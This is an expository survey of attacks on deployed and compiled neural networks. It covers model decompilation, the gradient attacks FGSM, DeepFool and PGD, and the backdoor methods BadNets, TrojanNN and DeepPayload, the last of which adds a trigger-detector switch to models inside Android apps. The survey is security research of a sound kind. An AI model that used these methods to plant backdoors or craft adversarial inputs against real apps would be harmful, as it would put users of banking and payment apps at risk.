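# Adversarial examples and backdoors against recovered or altered compiled neural networks

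## Compiled models and three kinds of access

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Phones, cameras and other small devices run such networks to recognise faces, read text or sort images. Developers often ship them as compiled programs, translated in advance into machine code for the device's processor. Compilation makes a network faster and much harder to read, but everyone who owns the device still has a complete copy. Researchers have shown that an owner can often turn this copy back into an ordinary model.

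Two known attacks become easier after that. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that an unmodified model gets it wrong, such as a photograph with a faint pattern added. A backdoor is hidden behaviour put into the model, which appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or object, called the trigger. Both produce wrong answers, and papers on compiled models tend to mention them together, but the attacker needs very different things for each. The difference depends on what a compiled model contains and what the attacker can do with it.

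### Operators, connections and weights

A trained network consists of operators, which are standard mathematical steps; connections, which determine where each step's output goes; and weights, the numbers fitted in training. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) adds the dimensions of each operator to this list, because rebuilding a network requires knowing the size of each step.

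*Export and Load Relax Executables*, a tutorial for the Apache TVM compiler, uses a small classifier that takes a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and returns ten scores, one per class (such as the digits 0 to 9). The first operator flattens the image into a row of 784 numbers. A fully connected layer then computes 128 different weighted sums of that row and adds a constant, the bias, to each. The ReLU operator replaces every negative result with zero. A second fully connected layer turns the 128 results into the ten scores, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The two layers hold 784 × 128 + 128 and 128 × 10 + 10 numbers, 101,770 in all. These numbers contain what the network has learned, and its structure can be written in four lines. Networks for photographs mostly replace full weighted sums with convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the image.

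A gradient is a list of sensitivities. It gives, for each number in some set, how much an output would move if that number moved a little. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. Someone who wants to fool a finished network is more interested in the gradient with respect to the pixels. For the small classifier the score of class k is

sₖ = cₖ + Σⱼ Vₖⱼ · max(0, bⱼ + Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ xᵢ)

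where the x are pixels, W and b belong to the first layer, and V and c to the second. The sensitivity of that score to pixel i is the sum of Vₖⱼ · Wⱼᵢ over those j whose first-layer sum came out above zero. Every factor in it is a stored weight. A person who has the weights can therefore calculate all 784 sensitivities at about the cost of running the network a second time. A person who sees only the scores can estimate them by nudging one pixel at a time, which takes 785 runs for a single image.

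Frameworks for building and training networks, such as PyTorch, calculate gradients automatically, but compiled programs usually have no code to do so. *Glow* (Rotem, Fix and colleagues, 2018) describes a compiler from Facebook that adds gradient computations to a network only when the developer needs them, and a program that just classifies images does not need them. Attackers therefore want a recovered model, which is the network reconstructed in an ordinary framework, where gradients are available again.

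### From graph to machine code

*Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026) divides a compiler's work into three stages. The front end reads the model and turns it into a computation graph, whose nodes are operators and whose edges are the arrays of numbers passed between them. The middle stage simplifies the graph and replaces each operator with more elementary steps. The back end then writes instructions for a particular processor.

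The graph of the small classifier starts with four nodes. Glow splits each fully connected layer into a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, so that engineers adding support for a new chip need to implement only a few basic operations. Since training is over, the compiler can also treat the weights as constants. It computes in advance anything that depends only on them and removes anything that doesn't affect the output.

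The next step is operator fusion, which *TVM* (2018), the paper that introduced that compiler, defines as combining several operators into one piece of code without saving the intermediate results in memory. Without fusion, the classifier would write its 128 sums to memory, read them back to add the biases, write them again, and read them once more for the ReLU. With fusion, it adds the biases and applies the ReLU while the sums are still inside the processor. Rotem and colleagues print a fused machine-code loop that Glow produced. Each pass takes 32 numbers, adds a second set to them, keeps the larger of each result and zero, and writes back once, with nothing in the code labelled as a ReLU. Wen and colleagues measured speedups of up to 8.21 times on graphs that suit fusion and little improvement on others.

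The compiler also rearranges the network's numbers in memory. Processors can load four or eight neighbouring values with one instruction, so a program runs faster if the values it uses together are stored side by side. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tool for recovering compiled networks, shows an array of 112 channels (layers of an image-like grid) that TVM had stored as 28 groups of four, with the four values for each position next to one another. Compilers do the same to the weights of a convolution. Anyone who copied those weights out of memory and assumed the ordinary order would recover the correct values but put most of them in the wrong positions.

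In the finished program, each operator or fused group of operators typically becomes one function. An ordinary decompiler can turn that function back into something like C code, but an analyst must still work out that the nested loops are, for example, a convolution with 16 filters. Rotem and colleagues gave the Glow compiler a high-level graph partly because it is "difficult to reverse engineer a sequence of 7 loops into a convolution", even for a good optimizing compiler. Liu and colleagues found that an analyst can identify an operator by its mathematics, which stays the same even though different compilers generate very different code for it.

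### Quantization

Many compilers also reduce the precision of a network, a step called quantization. Glow can replace 32-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers between −128 and 127, and it converts back with the formula

value = (input − offset) × scale

With a scale of 0.02 and an offset of −28, the 256 available integers cover the range from −2.00 to 3.10 in steps of 0.02. A weight of 0.437 becomes the integer −6, which represents 0.44. The classifier's 407 kilobytes of weights shrink to roughly a quarter of that size, and integer arithmetic takes less computation. A single scale would not suit a whole network, because values may lie between zero and one in one part and run into the hundreds in another. Glow therefore first runs the network on sample inputs, records the range at each stage, and compiles again with those ranges.

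Rounding can't be reversed, because a stored −6 could have come from an original weight of 0.437 or 0.441. Even a perfect reading of a quantized program therefore yields only an approximation of the network its maker trained. Rounding also turns a smooth function into a step function, so a tiny change in the input usually doesn't change the output. The exact gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and an attacker who wants a useful gradient has to build a floating-point substitute for the model.

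### Executables and model files

A deep learning compiler turns a deep neural network (DNN) into a program or library called a DNN executable. A model file, by contrast, stores a network that a separate runtime reads and executes. Google's LiteRT runtime, formerly TensorFlow Lite, loads .tflite files on phones, in browsers and on small devices. These files hold the network's operators, connections and weights in a published format that anyone with the standard tools can open. In Google's introductory examples, the newest version of LiteRT compiles the network for the device's processor when the app loads it, so the app still ships with the readable file. LiteRT also supports ahead-of-time compilation for neural processing units, which are chips built to run neural networks.

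*Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a DNN executable usually stores the model's structure as machine code in the instruction section and its weights in a read-only data section. The code is much smaller than the weights. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 23.5 million weights, Chen and colleagues report at most 216 kilobytes of code, in files that range from 0.3 to 90.7 megabytes. The smallest files come from Glow, which stores the weights in a separate file.

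TVM offers both arrangements. A developer can embed the weights in the library and ship a single file, or keep them in a second file that the program loads when it starts. The Apache TVM project prefers the second for most production use because the developer can then swap the weights without recompiling. Anyone else who can write to that file can also swap them. According to the project's documentation, a library from current TVM contains compiled operators and bytecode, a list of instructions for TVM's own small runtime, and does not run without that runtime. DNN executables are therefore not always fully self-sufficient, although they are commonly described that way.

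Glow matters mainly because many experiments used it. The repository that holds Glow's *Creating standalone executable bundles* has been read-only since 1 July 2025. PyTorch now has its own compiler, which packs a network into one file that runs without Python, according to PyTorch's *AOTInductor Deployment*.

Some developers compile a model to hide it. In *Model Binarisation*, an undated thread on the PyTorch forum, one developer asks whether Glow would keep clients from looking into a network, and is told that it should do a decent job because clients would have to work out the model from machine code. That answer was reasonable as long as nobody had automated this work.

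### Querying, reading and changing

Someone with an app on their own phone can do three things with the model inside it.

They can query the model by choosing inputs and looking at the answers. An attack that uses only queries is a black-box attack. Queries also allow a person to train an imitation on the pairs of inputs and answers, but Liu and colleagues give good reasons why this is laborious. The imitator needs many suitable inputs, which are hard to get if the model learned from private medical images. Training also takes hardware, and existing methods generally assume that the imitator already knows the network's architecture.

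They can read it: copy the file, inspect it, and watch the memory while it runs. A model file gives up its structure and weights almost at once. With an executable the reader first needs a model decompiler, a tool that reconstructs operators, connections and weights from the machine code. The one that Liu and colleagues built needs a single input of the right format, and a meaningless image will do. With a recovered model the reader can mount a white-box attack, one that uses the model's structure, weights and gradients. (NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term more broadly and includes knowledge of the training data, which the file does not supply.)

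Attackers can also change the model by writing different weights or code into the file. NIST calls power over a model's parameters "model control" and lists it separately from what an attacker knows. The separation is useful here because reading a file doesn't change it. Altering the copy on one's own phone doesn't affect the copies on other people's phones. To harm other people, the attacker must get them to run the altered copy, for instance through a supplier, a fake update or a repackaged app, and knowing every weight in the network doesn't help with that.

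| Access | Adversarial examples | Backdoors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Querying | Possible, at the price of many queries | Can set off a backdoor that is already there, cannot install one |
| Reading | Cheaper, because a recovered model supplies gradients | Helps to plan a change, installs nothing |
| Changing | Unnecessary | Necessary, and the victim must run the altered copy |

An adversarial example requires control only over the model's input. A backdoor in its original form requires more control than any other attack in NIST's classification, because the attacker plants the trigger in the training data and later shows it to the finished model. A compiled network has already been trained, so the attacker must change the file instead of poisoning the data. The trigger must still appear in the input.

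Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish crafted inputs from damage to the program. Crafted inputs exploit what the network has learned and work one at a time, while damage to the program, in their experiments, makes its outputs wrong for almost all ordinary inputs. A backdoored program falls in between, because it has been altered but still gives correct outputs for ordinary inputs.

### Two attacks in one sentence

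Li and colleagues write that attackers who have recovered a model can use white-box adversarial attacks and backdoor attacks against the executable, and that these attacks "can be directly implemented by editing executables and are difficult to detect". They describe this expected danger to explain why recovery matters, but they do not test it experimentally. The paper's four research questions are all about how well NeuroDeX recovers models.

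An adversarial example is an input that causes an error in a model the attacker has not edited. If an attacker instead rewrites the program until it misreads an ordinary stop sign, the attacker has altered the model, and the sign is not an adversarial example.

Editing a model can plant a backdoor, but it is doubtful that an attacker can edit the victim's model "directly". The recovered model runs in PyTorch, while the victim's program is machine code with fused operators and rearranged weights, so any change to the recovered model must be transferred to the compiled program. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can extract the executable, run it and monitor its memory, which amounts to full read access. They do not mention writing to someone else's device in their threat model.

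"Difficult to detect" also means something different for each attack. An integrity check tests whether a file is the one its maker released, for example by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the file's contents. An adversarial example leaves the file unchanged, so the check correctly passes but cannot detect the harmful input. A backdoored file differs from the original, so comparing its hash with the maker's will expose it even if the model answers every test question correctly, provided that somebody has the genuine hash and makes the comparison.

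## Adversarial examples and backdoors with full access to a model, 2013 to 2018

Research on adversarial examples in deep networks began in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a general-purpose optimisation method found such changes reliably, and altered pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, looked the same as the originals to the human eye. But the search was slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that it took more than 50 seconds for a single image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes.

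Over the next four years, researchers published three faster methods, which are still the textbook ones. All three are white-box attacks that follow the gradient with respect to the pixels.

### The fast gradient sign method

Training scores a network's mistakes with a loss, written J(θ, x, y). It is a number that grows as the network with weights θ becomes less inclined to give image x its correct label y. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed to raise the loss with one step:

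x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so each pixel moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. The largest change to any single pixel, called the max norm or ℓ∞ norm, is therefore at most ε. Within that bound, the method uses the change that would raise the loss most if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. It does not minimize the size of the change. For an attacker who wants a particular wrong label t, the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a variant that calculates the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

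Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a crude step works because networks are largely built from weighted sums. If a sum has n weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε · m · n. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the sum grows with the number of pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 192 times as many numbers as a greyscale digit of 28 by 28, so with weights of the same average size, the same ε changes the sum 192 times as much. Random noise of equal strength has much less effect because its signs match those of the weights only about half the time, so the changes mostly cancel.

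In their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They defend this large change by arguing that each pixel of a digit is essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the result. A much smaller change was enough for photographs. With an ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, GoogLeNet classified a panda as a gibbon.

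### DeepFool and a worked example

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues returned to the original problem of finding the smallest change. If k(x) is the label the network gives to image x, they look for

min ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

where ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary straight-line length of the change r. For a linear classifier with two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, the sign of f decides the class and the boundary between the classes is flat. The shortest way across is perpendicular to it, which gives an exact formula:

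r = −f(x) / ‖w‖₂² · w

For the two-input classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the point (3, 1) gives f = 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so it lies on the positive side. The weight vector (3, 4) has squared length 25, so DeepFool's step is −8/25 · (3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28), which has length 1.6. This step moves the point to (2.04, −0.28), where f is exactly zero. The point is then on the boundary but not across it, so DeepFool multiplies the final change by 1.02, and f becomes −0.16.

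The sign method lowers both coordinates by the same ε. Each unit of ε reduces f by 3 + 4 = 7, so an attacker needs slightly more than 8/7, or about 1.143, per coordinate. The straight-line length of this step is 1.616, longer than DeepFool's 1.6, but its largest change to one coordinate is 1.143, smaller than DeepFool's 1.28. On a linear classifier, each method finds the smallest change by its own measure. DeepFool's max-norm version also gives 8/7 per coordinate here, the same as the sign method with the smallest ε that works.

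The boundary of a neural network is usually curved, and the formula then gives only the distance to a flat approximation of it. Suppose f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 4, whose boundary is a circle of radius 2, and start from (4, 0). The gradient at that point is (8, 0) and f is 12, so the formula moves the point by −1.5, to (2.5, 0). That is still well outside the circle, because f falls more slowly as the point moves inward. DeepFool therefore calculates a new gradient at the new point and steps again, to 2.05 and then to about 2.0006. These steps approach the circle without ever crossing it, and the extra 2% moves the point across. On real networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three repetitions were typically enough. With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and moves toward the nearest. It is not guaranteed to find the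 smallest change that crosses a boundary.

For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, DeepFool's average change was 0.19% of the image's length, treating the change and the image as lists of numbers. The sign method's was 4.7%. Part of the gap arises because the comparison used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and measured changes by straight-line length, which the sign method does not try to keep small. By the max norm, on smaller networks, DeepFool's changes were roughly a third to a half the size of the sign method's. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per ImageNet image, and the sign method took 80.

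### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, kept the sign method's fixed limit on each pixel but took many small steps within it:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, t counts the steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under a max-norm limit of ε, if a pixel has changed by more than ε from its original value, Π reduces the change to ε. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, ε was 8 and α was 2. Because the attack recalculates the gradient after every step, it can follow curves in the loss that a single step would miss.

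Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the highest loss within the limit, but it can get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places, but with nearly the same loss. From these experiments they conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

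They also used the attack for defence. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change δ to each image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, the trainer attacks each image with PGD and trains the network on the result. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on sign-method examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that with larger changes this protection was hollow, since the networks adapted to the narrow set of examples that a single step produces and still failed against PGD. Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained against PGD, gave these results:

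| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87.3% |
| Sign method, using the network's own gradients | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, own gradients | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, own gradients | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, gradients of a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, gradients of a copy trained on unaltered images | 86.0% |

DeepFool measures how small a successful change can be, whereas PGD tests whether one exists within a chosen limit. An attack success rate means little without the limit used, because changing the limit can change how defences rank. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared published defences at different limits and found that 17 of those for CIFAR-10 moved at least five places in the ranking when the limit on straight-line distance changed.

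### Without the weights

The last two rows of the table concern an attacker who does not have the target's gradients. Such an attacker can estimate them from queries, nudging one input number at a time. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so 20 steps of PGD take 61,460 queries, while an attacker with the weights needs only the equivalent of about 40 runs. Using fewer queries is possible but loses some of the detail in the exact gradient. If the app reveals only the winning label, estimation is even harder, because a tiny nudge almost never changes the label and so provides no information.

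The other option is to attack a substitute model and hope that the result also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues had noticed that this often works, even between networks with different architectures or separate training data. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it by the same linearity that makes the sign method work. They argue that adversarial examples fill broad regions of the space of images, and that a change only has to point roughly along the target's gradient and be large enough. In their explanation, models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so their gradients point in similar directions. To test this, they made examples against a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, the two models chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. With a radial basis function network, which behaves much less linearly, the figure was 54.3%.

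The toy classifier shows how transfer can fail. Suppose a second model uses the same inputs with slightly different weights, g(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 5, which gives 10 at (3, 1). DeepFool's step against the first model lowers g only to 2.32, so the second model still classifies the input correctly. Lowering both coordinates by 1.5 takes f to −2.5 and g to −0.5, so both models misclassify it. A change just large enough to cross one model's boundary may not cross another's, and a larger change is more likely to cross both. This is consistent with what *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) found, that minimal changes transferred between ImageNet networks much less often than the earlier work on handwritten digits had suggested.

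Mądry and colleagues' table shows the limits of attacking through a substitute, even under favourable conditions. They separately trained a copy with the same architecture, data and training method as the target. The target correctly classified 64.2% of the adversarial examples made with this copy, compared with 50.0% of those made with its own gradients. Examples made with a copy trained only on unaltered images had almost no effect. An attacker who recovers the actual weights from a program does not have to guess how closely a substitute resembles the target. *DnD* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) later measured that advantage on a recovered model.

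### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training has improved considerably since 2017, but robust models still misclassify many images under attack and are less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack, with the same limit of 8 out of 255 that Mądry and colleagues used but a stronger set of attacks. On unaltered images it reaches 93.6%, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. For ImageNet, the 30 robust models average 73.12% on unaltered images and 46.69% under attack, even though the limit is only 4 out of 255.

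More computing power alone seems unlikely to make models fully robust. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that reaching human performance on CIFAR-10 with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors. The paper put human performance at only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original label, so some of the remaining errors come from the test itself. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe robustness to small, bounded changes as "largely unsolved".

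Models without adversarial training have hardly any robustness to lose. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that LLaVA-v1.5, which answers questions about images and had no such training, averaged a score of 1.0 over four tasks, with zero on two of them, when an attacker could change each pixel by 4 out of 255.

### BadNets

An attacker who controls training can add a weakness to a network instead of looking for existing ones. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer specifies the architecture and accepts the result if it does well on test images that the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer wants the network to pass that test and also to give the trainer's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears.

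Gu and colleagues achieved both by poisoning the training data. They added copies of training images that carried the trigger and a false label, and the network learned to associate the two. On MNIST, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in a corner that is otherwise always dark. They trained networks for all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. Error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not get the false label. The customer's test can't reveal the backdoor, because none of its images contain the trigger.

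They repeated the experiment with American traffic signs and a trigger about the size of a Post-it note, which showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The network classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the trigger. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of the 90.0% achieved by a network without the backdoor. But when the network was trained with the bomb trigger, its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer could have noticed by checking each class separately. The attack also worked on a real stop sign near their office, which the network classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence when it had a yellow Post-it note on it.

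The backdoor partly survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, the new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. The 25% drop in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract comes from a version in which they amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger, which also lowered accuracy on clean signs somewhat.

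Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone made neural networks robust to adversarial examples. Neural networks are meant to recognise particular features and treat them specially, and a backdoor uses that ability as intended.

### TrojanNN

BadNets requires the attacker to influence the original training. The attack in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), usually known as TrojanNN, starts from a trained model, with full access to its weights but no access to its training data. Like the gradient attacks, it uses the model to calculate the input it needs, adjusting the pixels inside a chosen shape until they strongly excite a few internal neurons. This pattern is the trigger. The attack then generates artificial images to replace the missing training data and retrains the later layers on them, with and without the trigger.

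Simpler approaches had failed. When Liu, Ma and colleagues retrained a face recogniser on public photographs carrying the trigger, the recogniser gave the attacker's answer for 99% of those photographs but only 36% of triggered images from the original data. An arbitrary logo also made a poor trigger because it affected many neurons weakly, and changing the weights enough to amplify that effect disrupted the model's normal behaviour.

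The full method lowered the face recogniser's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The recogniser identified faces with the trigger as the chosen person in 95.5% of cases on the original data and in all cases on outside photographs. When the trigger was present, the speech and age models gave the attacker's answer every time, and a model that judged the attitude of sentences did so about nine times in ten. By the paper's own timings, the attack on the face recogniser took about three and a half days on a laptop, nearly all of it to generate the artificial images, although the paper claims the attack takes less than a day. Attacks on the other four models took between about two and seven hours.

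### Frozen models

Neither BadNets nor TrojanNN seemed to threaten a network already installed on a phone. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, point out that both methods change the weights by training, whereas a deployed model's weights are frozen and stored in a form optimised for running. TrojanNN's triggers are also irregular patches of calculated pixels, which are hard to reproduce as an object in front of a camera. BadNets does not have this problem, because its trigger can be a physical object such as the Post-it note.

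The argument ruled out retraining the deployed copy in place, but not altering the network in other ways. DeepPayload adds a backdoor by changing the model's structure, without training the original network.

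## Attacks on model files taken from phone apps, 2019 to 2025

DeepPayload targeted model files in Android apps, where most attacks on deployed networks began. Anyone can download and unpack an app, and the model is often one of the files inside, in a documented format that is far easier to read than a standalone executable.

### How many models are open

*A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018) was the first large survey. It covered 16,500 apps and extracted 211 models, according to a 2024 review by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (*SoK*). The survey determined whether 120 of the models were protected. Developers had obfuscated 47 of them, making the files harder to understand, and had also encrypted 23 of those 47. The other 73 (61%) were unprotected.

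*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and counted only encrypted models as protected. Li and colleagues report in the NeuroDeX paper that it found 41% of machine-learning apps did not protect their models at all, and 66% of the protected ones could still be extracted. The share of models without protection ranged from 34% to 76% across the three stores, according to Nayan and colleagues.

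A newer count, in *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (2022), is hard to reconcile with these. The study classed a file as encrypted if its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its bytes are, exceeded 7.99 bits per byte. The maximum is 8, and encrypted data comes close to it. After a manual check, the study counted 520 encrypted models, which it gives as 0.25% of the total. It also mentions a collection of 23,466 models, and 520 of those would be 2.2%. Either figure is far below the 59% of apps with protected models implied by the 2020 survey. Counting files instead of apps may explain part of the gap, since one app can contain many models, but probably not all of it. Unprotected models are clearly common, but their exact share is uncertain.

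Encryption does not fully protect a model either, because the app has to decrypt the model before running it, which leaves a readable copy in memory. Nayan and colleagues add that some apps ship with the key. Still, extraction often fails. In a pilot for *THEMIS* (2025), a published extraction method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some extracted models lacked the input and output descriptions needed to use them. In other cases, the app used an unfamiliar decryption function, and the method captured memory that did not contain a valid model.

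Even an open file can be of little use to someone who doesn't know what its inputs and outputs mean. For example, a classifier may return 40 numbers while the app stores the names of the 40 classes elsewhere.

### Getting the gradients back

The TFLite runtime does not compute gradients, so an attacker who can read a .tflite file still cannot directly run a gradient-based attack such as PGD on it.

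Early attackers got around this by using substitute models. Many developers adapt a public model instead of training their own, and the 2022 survey found 175 apps that used public models under new names. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a different review from the one by Nayan and colleagues, describes an attack that finds the public model most similar to the one in the app and uses it to make adversarial examples. The attack succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps whose models were adapted from public ones. Other researchers trained substitutes on the app's outputs.

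In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024), Zhou, Gao and colleagues converted the app's own model instead. They collected 173,905 Google Play apps, found TFLite code in 674 of them and extracted 244 models. Existing conversion software could turn only 16 of these models (6.6%) into PyTorch models that support gradients. Their tool, REOM, converted 226 (92.6%).

Most of the obstacles came from optimisations for phones. Many files store weights as 8-bit integers, for which PyTorch does not calculate gradients. REOM converts these to floating-point values once, using the same kind of scale-and-offset formula as Glow, and keeps the converted values. When PyTorch has no equivalent for an operator, REOM does the same arithmetic with simpler operators. Custom and outdated operators caused all 18 failures.

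The conversion was accurate enough for an attack. For most models, it changed the outputs by less than 0.001 of their range. On nine image classifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested in detail, accuracy changed by at most 1.36 percentage points.

They then attacked these nine classifiers with PGD and with a closely related method that also repeats the sign step, and the two gave almost the same results. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on similar public models that they had retrained for each task. In both cases they gave the finished images to the original TFLite model and counted how many of its previously correct answers became wrong. The averages below are calculated from their PGD results:

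| Permitted length of the change | Substitute, average of nine | Converted model, average of nine | Substitute, ImageNet model | Converted model, ImageNet model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.2% | 35.9% | 4.56% | 89.03% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 51.1% | 5.62% | 96.14% |
| 1.0 | 17.3% | 99.4% | 10.23% | 99.65% |

The paper's abstract reports that success rose from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller. Both numbers are for the ImageNet model, the first from the substitute at the largest length and the second from the converted model at the smallest. The ImageNet model was also unusually easy to fool. At a length of 0.01, the attack changed fewer than 3% of the answers of four of the other models.

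The last row is better evidence, because both attackers have the same limit and the result holds for all nine models. The success rate was at least 96% with the converted model and at most 42% with the substitute. The gap was larger when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, with rates of at least 71% and at most 11%, respectively.

These lengths are hard to compare with those in other papers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the length covers the whole image, 0.01 is a change of less than three brightness steps in a single pixel of an ordinary photograph, so the measure is presumably scaled in some way. The two attackers can still be compared with each other, since both used the same measure.

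Zhou and colleagues fed their images directly to the models. In a real app, a picture usually comes from a camera, and the app resizes it and adjusts its pixel values before passing it to the model. Huang and colleagues describe a later tool, TIM, that rebuilds this preparation code along with the model, so a tester can include those steps. An attacker must still get the altered picture in front of the victim's camera or into the victim's files.

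Little work on phone models defends against adversarial attacks. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on attacks and defences for models that run on the user's device. About a third of the attack papers study adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers address them.

### A backdoor beside the network

DeepPayload needs no gradients, but it changes the model file. Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind NeuroDeX) took the idea from backdoors in ordinary software, where a programmer can hide an extra instruction behind an "if" statement so that it runs only when a message contains a secret word. Neural networks have no "if" statement, and all their operators normally run on every input, so DeepPayload uses arithmetic to get the same effect.

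The altered model contains the original network f and, beside it, a much smaller network called the trigger detector. Both receive the same image x. The original network calculates its usual answer f(x), while the detector estimates the probability that the trigger is in the picture. A switch m is 1 if that probability is above one half and 0 otherwise. The model's final answer is

output = m · t + (1 − m) · f(x)

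where t is an answer that the attacker fixed in advance. Suppose the original network distinguishes cats from dogs and gives a picture of a cat the scores 0.90 and 0.10. The attacker has chosen t = (0.01, 0.99), and the trigger is a red warning icon. Without the icon m is 0, and the model returns 0.90 and 0.10 as before. With the icon m is 1, the original scores drop out, and the model answers "dog" with 99% confidence.

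This switch's gradient is zero almost everywhere, which would be a problem during training but does not matter in a finished model.

The design also explains why the attack needs neither the original training data nor any retraining of the victim's network. BadNets and TrojanNN store the normal task and the backdoor in the same weights, so they need training images to teach the backdoor without damaging the normal task. DeepPayload leaves the weights of f unchanged and trains only the detector to recognise the attacker's object, a task unrelated to the victim's. Li and colleagues trained it on five photographs of each trigger and a public image collection. They describe the attack as requiring no training, which is true only of the victim's model.

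To test the detector, 30 people each took 12 photographs, some with a trigger in view and some without. The triggers were a warning icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T and a face mask.

| Trigger | Triggered photographs recognised | All photographs judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning icon | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 81.0% |
| Handwritten T | 58.1% | 78.5% |

For the best trigger, the detector recognised 89.3% of the triggered photographs, which is the attack success rate. The abstract gives the rate at which the backdoor can be triggered as 93.5%, but that is the detector's overall accuracy, which also counts clean photographs it correctly ignored. For the handwritten letter, the backdoor would have failed about four times in ten. Li and colleagues say that attackers can improve their chances by controlling the object's size, angle and lighting, and that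 more example photographs would help.

The effect on normal use was small. The detector has about 31,000 weights, less than 1% as many as the smallest network the researchers altered. It added between 0.2 and 1.3 milliseconds per image for five well-known classifiers, though they measured this on a server, not a phone. On 2,000 clean ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. Since the original network's outputs are unchanged, these losses come from pictures in which the detector wrongly identified a trigger.

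Li and colleagues then collected 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 with TensorFlow or TFLite models. They replaced the models automatically, and 54 of the apps still ran normally without crashing. This result does not show that anyone triggered the backdoor in all 54. Twenty-one of these apps had more than 100,000 downloads, and they included payment and banking apps. Others were demonstrations with a thousand downloads or fewer.

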